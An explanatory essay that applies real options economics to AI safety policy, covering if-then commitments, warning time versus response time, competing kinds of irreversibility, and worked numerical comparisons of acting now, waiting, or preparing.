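# Real options and AI safety commitments when the warning time is unknown

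## Real options, if-then commitments and warning time

Real options analysis is a branch of economics that puts a value on the freedom to decide later. Economists developed it for investments such as factories and research programmes, where a firm can spend today or wait until it knows more about the market. AI developers and governments face a similar decision. They can take a precaution before anyone has shown that AI poses a real danger, or wait until a sign of danger appears. A precaution here means any costly step that lowers the chance or size of harm from AI, such as stronger security or a pause in development.

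The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly and evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Several leading developers have responded by promising that if a model reaches a stated capability, they will have stated safeguards in place or delay. Whether this is a sensible way to wait depends largely on how far ahead of the harm the warning sign appears and how long the safeguards take to work.

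### What the freedom to wait is worth

A real option is the right, without the duty, to take a costly step later, once the holder knows more. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) explains that the word "real" distinguishes it from financial options. The buyer of a call option may purchase a share at a fixed price for a certain period, and uses that right if the share rises or lets it lapse if the share falls. A firm that could build a factory is in a similar position. Building the factory is called exercising the option, and it ends the firm's freedom to decide later because the firm cannot get its money back. Selling the factory is little help when the whole industry is in trouble. If the price of steel collapses, for example, a steel mill loses its value to every other steel company too.

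The standard illustration is the widget factory in Dixit and Pindyck (1994), *Investment under uncertainty*. The figures used here come from Siddiqui (2011), *TIØ 1*, a university lecture on investment in energy markets. The factory can be built instantly for 1,600 dollars and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 dollars this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100 dollars, with equal probability, and stay there. Interest is 10 percent, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 dollars today, and a dollar every year forever, starting next year, is worth 1/0.1 = 10 dollars today.

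Suppose the firm builds now. It pays 1,600, sells its first widget for 200, and can expect an average of 200 a year from then on, which is worth 2,000 today:

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

The result is positive, so the firm should go ahead under the usual business-school rule, which is to accept any project whose expected returns, in today's money, exceed its cost.

Now suppose it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen. Half the time it pays 1,600 next year, which is 1,455 in today's money, and receives 300 a year for ever, worth 3,000. The other half of the time it does nothing:

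½ × (−1,455 + 3,000) + ½ × 0 ≈ 773

Waiting is better by about 173. This difference is the value of waiting, which the firm gains by deciding later with more information. The table splits each strategy into its two outcomes to show where the gain comes from. The last row adds a firm that delays for a year and then builds whatever the price.

| Strategy | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
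| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait, build only if the price rises | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |
| Build next year regardless | 1,545 | −455 | 545 |

If the price rises, the firm that waited is about 55 worse off than the firm that built at once, because it missed 200 in sales and saved only about 145 by paying later. Waiting is still worthwhile because it avoids a loss of 400 if the price falls. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain from waiting is half of 400 minus half of 55, or about 173.

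Economists call this the bad news principle, which Siddiqui traces to work by Ben Bernanke in 1983. The best timing depends heavily on how bad the bad case is, but not on how good the good case is, as long as the firm would build in the good case. If the good price were 400 instead of 300, building now and waiting would each be worth 500 more, so the gap between them would still be 173. If the bad price were 50 instead of 100, the gap would grow to about 423.

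The same result can be shown by counting the lost option as part of the cost of building, as Pindyck (1990) does in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, which uses the same factory at half the scale. In the full-sized version, a firm that builds today pays 1,600 and gives up an option worth 773, for a total cost of 2,373 against a factory worth 2,200. Siddiqui calculates that building at once is the better choice only if the factory costs less than about 1,283.

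Waiting is not always right. If the firm must build now or never, Pindyck notes, it has no option to lose and should build. Waiting is also worth less when the firm has less time to delay or delay costs more, for instance when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

The example also makes assumptions that favor waiting. The firm knows when it will learn the price, and it will then know whether to build. The factory is ready as soon as the firm orders it, and the firm loses at most a year's sales by waiting. A developer deciding when to put safeguards on an AI model can't count on any of these conditions.

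### A promise to act later

The conditional promises that AI developers make today go back to 2023. In September of that year METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a kind of policy in which a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle, how it will test for anything beyond that level, and what it will do if a model gets there, including a pause. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, later wrote the fullest introduction to it for general readers. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if that is what it takes to have them ready. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to the president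 of Anthropic, one of the companies with such a policy, and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.)

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove much of the protection this scarcity provides.

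The "if" part names a capability, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire. Here, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The ideal test would be to give such people the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can do that safely. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to be a good adviser on the real task, which is much harder.

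The danger level is the capability at which serious harm becomes possible without the promised precaution. The trigger is the observable sign, usually a test result, that sets off that precaution. Developers generally try to place the trigger below the danger level to leave a buffer.

The "then" part of the example has two requirements. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The first requirement does little without the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. When Karnofsky wrote, neither problem had a dependable solution. Users could get around refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and strong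 security requires many separate practices, where a failure in any one can compromise the whole.

If the developer cannot meet the requirements, it should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

Much of the appeal of this arrangement is political. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can support the commitment because they think it will bring in strong safeguards soon. People who expect it in several decades, or never, can support it because they think it will require little more than some testing. They need to agree only that a model with this capability would need these safeguards. METR made the same argument to people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought worry was premature, but added that the evaluations have to be accurate enough. Repeated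 false alarms would undermine the commitment's appeal to people who think the danger is distant.

The agreement covers people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, but not obviously those who disagree about how much notice there will be. Someone who expects models to go from harmless to dangerous within a few months has good reason to want the safeguards built beforehand, even if that change is far off. Karnofsky concedes part of this, saying that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

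In real options terms, an if-then commitment is a decision to wait, with a plan for acting later. The test result corresponds to next year's price, and installing the safeguards to building the factory. Waiting lets the developer avoid the bad case, in which it pays for expensive safeguards against a danger that never arrives.

A firm with a real option to build a factory has no duty to build, and it needs none because it will want to build when the price goes up. But a developer whose model has just reached the trigger may well not want to act, because the developer bears the burden of the delay, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The commitment is supposed to create a duty to act, but it does so only as long as the developer stands by it. Anthropic (2026) has already replaced its original promise to pause with a looser one.

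Developers sometimes act when a trigger is met. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 "High" after testing, which called for extra protection under the company's framework. OpenAI then introduced deployment safeguards, started a Trusted Access programme and published the test results. GPT-5.5 had completed a demanding cyberattack test in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so the result triggered no requirements under that policy. A developer can wait for a warning sign this way only if it has decided in advance what the sign is.

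### Two clocks

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a real-options model of when firms should adopt AI, Tewari (2026) repeats a caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every staged decision is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a meaningful choice at the end. For a precaution against AI, the right to act later is worth little if the harm comes before the safeguard works, and the loss in that case may have no useful limit. Both of these conditions therefore depend on whether the warning time is longer than the time needed to get the safeguard working.

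Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the moment it can do serious harm. Response time is the time between that same sign and a working precaution, and it includes the testing and the deciding as well as the building. Both clocks start together. Here is a timeline with invented numbers:

| Month | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A test gives the first usable sign |
| 2 | Further tests confirm it |
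| 3 | The company decides to act |
| 9 | The safeguard is working |

The response time is nine months. If the danger could do serious harm from month 12, the company finishes three months early, and waiting has saved it the cost of acting before it knew whether it needed to. If the danger could do harm from month 6, there are three months without protection, even though the test worked and everyone kept their promise. If W is the warning time and R is the response time, the precaution is in time when R ≤ W. Otherwise, the period of exposure is R − W.

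The delay clause in an if-then commitment is meant to lengthen W. As long as a developer keeps a dangerous model unreleased and secure, users cannot do harm with it, and the company can take its nine months or more. The delay does not work if someone steals the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall a model whose weights they have published. One company's delay also does not stop another from reaching the same capability.

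Developers can estimate R reasonably well because it consists mostly of their own work. W is much harder to estimate because it depends on how fast capabilities grow between the first sign and the danger level, and on whether anyone was running the right test when the sign first became visible. Since W is unknown, anyone considering an if-then commitment has to work with the probability that W is shorter than R, in which case waiting for the trigger leaves too little time.

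Climate economists have studied a similar problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) summarises a model in which policymakers learn about the climate over time. Waiting can be the best policy if they learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action has extra value if they learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly.

The evidence so far on AI and biological weapons looks closer to the slow-learning case. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might resolve the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Testing alone can therefore use up a good part of the response time, though this does not show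 that the danger is close. Anthropic chose to put the relevant safeguards in place while it was still unsure.

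## Two kinds of irreversibility that pull in opposite directions

In the factory example, building was the only irreversible step. Decisions about AI usually involve two kinds of irreversible loss. A developer or government cannot recover what it spends on a precaution, so it has a reason to wait until it knows it needs one. But waiting may allow harm that society cannot undo, which is a reason to act sooner. People who apply real options to AI regulation can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which loss they count.

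### The option not to pass a law

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for holding back. Many people worry that AI companies move quickly while governments move slowly, but Rinehart does not consider this gap in itself a reason to legislate. A regulator has a "regulatory real option", meaning it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it sees where the problems are. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so the regulator should count this loss along with the rule's immediate costs and benefits, just as the firm counted its lost option as part of the cost of the factory.

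On this view, existing rules still apply to AI during the wait. Rinehart points to more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. Rinehart grants that companies using AI dislike the uncertainty and that some ask for new laws to reduce it, but thinks badly drafted state laws could leave them worse off.

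The argument depends on laws being hard to reverse. If a legislature could repeal a bad AI law without difficulty, it would give up nothing by passing one, but repeal is rarely that easy. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that environmental policies carry large political sunk costs because governments find it difficult to adopt a policy or to change one already in place. The same may well be true of AI laws.

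Rinehart says much less about irreversible harm. Rinehart replies to critics who think the risks are too high to wait that regulators already have strong tools, that speculative risks call for federal action instead of rushed state laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection helps only if the warning time is longer than the response time. If existing powers are too weak, the response time includes the time needed to pass the law that the legislature put off.

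### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists developed the opposite argument in 1974. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Suppose a planner is unsure how much people will value the land in future but expects to find out. Preserving it then has an extra value beyond its expected benefits, because the planner can still develop the land later but cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even if the planner is not averse to risk.

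The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In this example, the numbers are invented and measure the benefit to society compared with keeping the weights private. Publishing brings a benefit of 4 this year. From next year on, it brings a further 20 if the model is harmless, or a loss of 12 if criminals find a serious use for it. The two cases are equally likely, and by next year everyone will know which is true.

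| Strategy | Model is harmless | Model is harmful | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish now | 24 | −8 | 8 |
| Wait a year, then publish regardless | 20 | −12 | 4 |
| Wait a year, publish only if harmless | 20 | 0 | 10 |

A developer that forgets it will learn something compares 8 with 4 and publishes now, while one that plans to use the information compares 8 with 10 and waits. The quasi-option value is 10 − 4 = 6, which is what the information adds once the developer has decided to wait. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes this from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which measures the net advantage of keeping the choice open. Here that advantage is 10 − 8 = 2, which corresponds to the 173 dollars the factory owner gained by waiting.

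This example depends on publication being irreversible. If the developer could recall the weights, it would publish now, collect the 4, and withdraw the model next year if it proved harmful. That strategy is worth 4 + ½ × 20 = 14, so waiting would be a mistake. The example also assumes that the news will arrive even if nobody publishes.

### Both kinds in one calculation

Rinehart counts what society loses by adopting a rule too early, and Arrow and Fisher count what it loses by allowing permanent damage. Pindyck includes both losses in one calculation. He describes money spent on a policy as a sunk cost and the lasting damage it prevents as a "sunk benefit".

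His example is a policy that ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. It costs 2 billion dollars, none of which society can get back. The pollutant breaks down slowly, at 2 percent a year. Each ton in the environment now does 20 dollars of damage a year. In ten years the damage per ton will change to either 10 or 30 dollars a year, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 4 percent.

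The policy would prevent damage worth 2.5 billion dollars in today's money, so adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Pindyck compares this with waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage has risen to 30 dollars a ton.

By waiting, society avoids paying 2 billion today and takes on an even chance of paying it in ten years, when it is worth 1.34 billion in today's money. The expected saving is

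2 − ½ × 1.34 = 1.33 billion

But emissions during those ten years do damage worth 0.82 billion. There is also an even chance that the damage falls to 10 dollars a ton and society never adopts the policy, and the pollution after that adds 0.42 billion to the expected loss. The expected loss from waiting totals 1.24 billion, so waiting is still slightly better. The table shows how the answer changes when Pindyck changes one assumption at a time.

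| Assumption changed | Saved by waiting (billion dollars) | Lost by waiting (billion dollars) | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant breaks down at 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Damage in ten years is 0 or 40 dollars a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

Longer-lasting pollution makes early action better, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. Early action is also better than waiting if society can reverse most of the policy's cost. The second point matters for Rinehart's argument, because a government worried about entrenching a bad rule can write one that is easier to repeal.

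The last row is more surprising because waiting is far more attractive even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", a counterpart to the bad news principle for factories. Since he keeps the average damage at 20 dollars, the value of waiting depends only on the regret society avoids if damage turns out to be low. If damage turns out to be high, society adopts the policy in year ten and emissions stop at once.

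That last assumption needs checking before anyone applies the principle to AI. If serious harm could happen during the wait, or if the precaution took years to start working, the high-damage case would affect the decision after all, because society would regret having waited, possibly much more than it would regret an unnecessary policy.

An earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), models a society that can adopt the policy at any time while the damage per ton moves up and down at random. If the future were certain, society should act once the damage reached 16 dollars a ton. With random movements of about 20 percent a year, it should wait until the damage reaches 32 dollars, and with 40 percent, until almost 60. More uncertainty always means more delay in this model, because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while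 waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

If a company offers a chatbot through its own website, a month's delay in regulating it adds roughly a month of whatever harm it does. But if a company is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, even one day's delay in stopping it can make the harm permanent.

### When expecting to learn does not justify caution

In Arrow and Fisher's setting, the prospect of learning more is a reason for extra caution today. Later economists found that this does not hold in general, though they did not dispute that a serious danger can justify caution. They compared two societies facing the same danger, one expecting scientists to learn more about it and the other expecting no news, and asked whether the first should be more careful now than the second.

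*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) starts with an all-or-nothing choice. Taking the irreversible step leaves no further decision to make, so later information is useful only to someone who has not taken it. The prospect of better information can therefore only count against taking the step. Publishing a model's weights is close to this kind of choice.

Many choices are a matter of degree, and for these Epstein gives a more general condition. Let J(x, p) be the best result a planner can expect after choosing an amount x now and later holding beliefs p about the world. The important quantity is the marginal value of x, which is the gain from choosing slightly more of it:

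- If the marginal value is a convex function of p, so that its graph curves upward, the planner should choose more x when expecting better information.
- If it is concave, so that its graph curves downward, the planner should choose less.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

This works because better information spreads the planner's later beliefs more widely around the same average. That wider spread raises the average value of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average value of a concave one.

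Epstein applies the condition to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. If the planner later wants more farmland than there is, an extra acre left unpaved now is worth the difference between its value as farmland and its value as highway. If the planner would rather have the highway, the acre is worth nothing extra, because the planner can still pave it then. This extra value can rise but never fall below zero, which makes it convex. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore pave less now.

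The intuition fails for household saving. Money spent today is gone, so spending is irreversible too. Yet Epstein shows that people who expect to learn about the future sooner do not always spend less.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a case closer to environmental policy, in which people use a substance that may do damage later and the damage builds up with total use. Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects. People expect to manage the substance better later and so to be better off, which gives them less reason to cut back now. But how much they use later will depend on what they learn, which makes their future more uncertain and gives them a reason to be careful.

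Which effect wins depends on how people's well-being v changes with what they consume. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they want to set something aside when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that expected learning reliably justifies more caution today only if

P ≥ 2A

In words, prudence must be at least twice risk aversion. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if there are only two possible levels of damage, or if v belongs to a family of functions that economists often use. For other functions, it may or may not be sufficient.

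The condition is simpler under the common assumption that people have constant relative risk aversion γ. At consumption level c, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues find that expecting better information cuts today's use from 10 units to 4, or to below 2 if people cannot later remove what they have added. With γ = 2, expecting better information raises today's use if people can reverse it. If they cannot, use falls over part of the range and rises over another.

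Nobody has settled the value of γ. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. Gollier and Treich's *Option Value and Precaution* concludes that the case for acting early because more information is coming has a "weak economic basis". Narain, Hanemann and Fisher's *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005) is more favorable, finding that irreversibility justifies keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised, though this justification can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

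For AI, the argument is therefore strongest when the decision is all-or-nothing and the information will arrive anyway. When the decision is how quickly to spread AI through the economy, expecting to know more soon does not by itself determine whether to speed up or slow down.

### Adopting AI while learning about its harms

Two economic models give conflicting answers to that question about the speed of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to go back. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models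 even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

In the main numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one is still coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to arrive soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using it would be stuck and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow as the risk falls.

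If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years under the best policy. If it improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement slows adoption. Rapid growth also makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the very large benefits that come later. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

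In this model, private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by taxing early use or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts of how long AI should take to spread. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, and the calculation breaks down if the technology improves at that rate or faster. The calculation also assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

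Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops the assumption that society can find out whether AI is harmful without using it, which he calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, society learns by doing. It chooses a level of adoption x, from 0 (no adoption) to 1 (full adoption), and if AI is harmful, the harm comes to light before the second period with probability x.

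Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage in each period if AI is harmful, and μ the chance that it is. Let δ be the weight society gives to the second period. If society can withdraw AI once it proves harmful, adopting it fully in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the second period, when society keeps AI only if it has turned out to be harmless. The total is positive if

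μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation gives a plus.) Without learning, society should adopt AI only if μ < b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25 to about 39 percent. Society accepts an expected loss at first because it will then learn whether to continue.

The next table uses the same values in Gans's equations to show how much society should adopt AI in the first period. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm, if there is one, before the second period.

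| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, AI can be withdrawn | Learning by use, AI cannot be withdrawn | Lab learning, AI cannot be withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows where the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman comes from. The last two columns both assume that society cannot go back after adopting AI. If society can learn about the harm in a laboratory, it should wait for the results before using AI at all, but if only use reveals the harm, it should adopt more than two-thirds of the technology immediately. In the second row, a society that would otherwise reject AI adopts almost half of it to learn about the harm.

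The same change reverses the answer in the published-weights example. If people could learn about the harm only after publication, waiting a year would be worth 4 instead of 10. Publishing now would still be worth 8, so it would be better than waiting, even though the developer could never recall the weights.

The case for learning by use weakens, however, as the possible damage grows. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to the harms of earlier information technology. If the damage, d, is 100 instead of 4, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below about 2 percent, even if it can withdraw AI afterwards. A catastrophe that prevents any recovery may leave no second period in which to use what was learned.

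Neither side applies its assumption to every harm. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption may teach society about misuse, and they suggest future research on trying the technology in a few sectors. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way after release, as many drugs and physical products do, but less well when people change their behavior in response to AI. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accepts that some effects of AI will probably be hard to reverse. He recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them.

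The better assumption therefore depends on the danger. A developer can test whether a model gives useful advice on making weapons without releasing it to the public, but nobody can find out in a laboratory how ten years of chatbot use will affect schools.

### Rules that can change

A government has alternatives to doing nothing or passing a permanent law. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with several real options. The government can delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence comes in.

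Gibson and Tang's paper is about how to assess proposed AI rules. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is difficult because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and some of the possible harm is close to existential. The paper discusses several other methods, including break-even analysis, which asks how much harm a rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Gibson and Tang think policymakers should lean towards caution because the potential harm is so large. They also want governments to keep monitoring the rules and the technology, and to be willing to reopen old decisions.

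Rinehart values flexibility, as do Gibson and Tang in the Harvard paper. Rinehart wants to keep it by not passing the law, while Gibson and Tang think a government can pass a law and still keep much of its flexibility. Pindyck's example supports Gibson and Tang if repeal recovers most of the cost. Acting early was better when society could recover 90 percent, but if it could recover less than 62.5 percent, reversing the policy would never be worthwhile and waiting would remain the better choice.

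Whether AI laws can meet that condition is uncertain. A legislature can repeal a law or give it an expiry date, but companies won't recover the money they have already spent on complying with it. Some of them may also lobby to keep a rule that holds back their competitors.

### Which choice is harder to undo, and which one produces the information?

These two questions are a quick way to check a claim that real options theory favors waiting or acting. For a developer considering whether to publish a model's weights, publishing is clearly harder to undo than holding them back. The developer can also learn a good deal by first testing the model and offering it through its own service. Holding the weights back is therefore better unless the benefits of publishing immediately are very large.

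Rinehart's argument for waiting is weak against a law that requires developers to report the results of their safety tests, because a legislature could repeal the law fairly easily and regulators would know less without it. The argument is stronger against a large licensing system with its own agency. Such a system would be difficult to dismantle, and regulators might learn little from it that they could not learn from the reports.

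Sometimes the choice that is harder to undo is also the only one that produces the information needed to decide. Allowing language models in schools may be such a case. A government can then make the irreversible step smaller, for example by letting a few schools use the models for a year while the others continue as before. Most pupils would then lose nothing if the trial went badly.

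## Acting now, waiting or preparing: the comparison with numbers

A government that tries language models in a few schools can learn from its mistakes while they are still small, but a developer guarding against a catastrophe may get only one warning. The developer therefore has to weigh what it saves by waiting against the chance that the warning comes too late. The following calculation illustrates this choice with invented numbers. It has no discounting, so a cost counts the same whether it falls this year or in ten years.

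### The rule

This comparison covers one danger, which is real with probability p, and one precaution, which costs C. If the danger is real and the precaution is not working in time, the loss is D. A developer that waits starts the precaution when the trigger fires. The trigger always fires at the start of the warning time if the danger is real, and fires as a false alarm with probability q if it is not. F(R) is the probability that the warning time is shorter than the response time R.

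Acting now costs C whatever happens, assuming that the precaution works and is ready before any harm. Waiting costs, on average,

[p + (1 − p)q]C + pF(R)D

The first part is the price of the precaution times the chance that the trigger fires, rightly or wrongly. The second part is the expected harm, which requires both a real danger and too short a warning. Acting now is cheaper when

F(R) > (1 − p)(1 − q)C / (pD)

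The numerator is the money a developer expects to save by waiting, because one that waits never pays for the precaution if the danger is not real and no false alarm occurs. The denominator is the expected loss if nobody ever takes the precaution.

Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real (p = 0.1), false alarms have a 20 percent chance (q = 0.2), the precaution costs 10 and the loss would be 1,000. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 / 100 = 0.072, so the developer should act now if the chance of too short a warning is above 7.2 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the warning would come early enough at least about 13 times out of 14.

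To find F(R), the developer needs some idea of how warning times vary. The simplest assumption is that once the first sign has appeared, the chance of serious harm is the same every month. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the average warning time is 24 months, the hazard after the sign is 1/24, or about 4 percent a month, and

F(R) = 1 − e^(−R/24)

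If the warning time follows an exponential distribution and the response time is six months, F(R) is 22 percent, about three times the threshold. The expected loss is 24.9 from waiting and 10 from acting now. Of the 24.9, 1.0 comes from taking the precaution when the danger is real, 1.8 from taking it after a false alarm, and 22.1 from expected harm.

A developer that needs six months to respond can be too late even when the average warning is two years, because under this distribution many warnings are much shorter than the average and a few very long ones raise it. Waiting would be cheaper than acting now only if the developer could respond in less than about 1.8 months, or if the average warning were longer than about 80 months.

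Frequent false alarms also make waiting less attractive, because responding to them reduces what a developer saves by waiting. Raising the chance of a false alarm from zero to one half lowers the threshold from 9 percent to 4.5 percent.

Leaving out discounting favors acting now, because a developer that waits pays later. The effect is modest unless the trigger is many years away. At 4 percent interest, with future harm discounted at the same rate as future money, waiting would cost the same as acting now only if the trigger were about 23 years away.

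### What preparation buys

Preparation is a smaller early expense that shortens the response time without taking the full precaution. A developer might design a security upgrade and agree terms with suppliers, for example, but not install anything. Suppose this costs 2 now, cuts the response time from six months to one, and leaves 8 to pay if the trigger fires. The chance of too short a warning falls to 4.1 percent, and the average cost is

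2 + 0.28 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.041 × 1,000 ≈ 8.3

| Strategy | Paid now | Expected later spending | Expected harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 24.9 |
| Prepare, then act at the trigger | 2 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

Preparing does better than waiting almost entirely because it shortens the response time. Its advantage over acting now is much smaller, and would disappear if preparation left the response time above about 1.4 months. At two months, the total would be 12.2.

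The best strategy depends heavily on the loss, D. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is cheapest when D is below about 80, preparing is cheapest between about 80 and 1,400, and acting now is cheapest above that. If D is 10,000, one month of exposure costs 41 on average, four times the cost of the whole precaution. People who agree about the chance of a danger and the speed of the response can therefore still disagree about what to do because they assume different losses.

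Preparation also depends on the trigger working. When a real danger gives no usable sign, the warning time is effectively zero and a fast response doesn't help. If a real danger has a 10 percent chance of giving no usable sign, the average cost of preparing rises to about 18, and acting now is again the best of the three options.

### Why the average warning time can mislead

Suppose the developer knows it will have 12 months' warning. It needs six months to respond, so it is always ready in time, and waiting costs only 2.8, the expected cost of the precaution. Now suppose the warning will be either 2 or 22 months, with equal probability. The average is still 12 months, but the developer is too late half the time, and waiting costs 52.8.

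A forecast that gave only the average warning time would be the same in both cases. Preparing costs 4.2 in each, because a developer that can respond in one month is ready even after the shorter warning. Preparing would waste 1.4 if the 12 months were certain, but save nearly 49 if they were not.

More spread in the warning time can also help. If the developer is certain to get four months' warning, it always acts too late. If the warning is equally likely to be one month or seven, which also averages four, it acts in time in half of cases. The developer therefore has to estimate F(R), the probability that the warning is too short, from tests, forecasts and past incidents. Neither the average warning nor the amount of uncertainty is a good substitute.

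Economists have found something similar for firms that face a bad event on an unknown date. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda study a firm deciding when to launch a product. The market grows until some unknown date and then shrinks, perhaps because a better product has appeared. The firm can't recover the cost of launching, so it would regret launching just before the decline.

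In the numerical example, the expected date of the peak is two periods away. When the variance rises from 5 to 40 and this average stays fixed, the firm launches after 0.2 periods instead of 0.58, whereas standard real options theory predicts that it will wait longer. The firm's decision depends on the hazard at the moment it is about to launch. A higher variance moves much of the probability to the very near and very distant future. If the market is still growing after a short wait, the near dates have passed and the decline is probably a long way off.

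Standard theory also predicts that more uncertainty cannot reduce the value of a real option. Here the value of being able to launch rises from 560 to 627 as the variance increases from 5 to 8, but falls to 598 when the variance reaches 40. The firm can avoid a decline that comes while it waits, but not one that comes immediately after launch.

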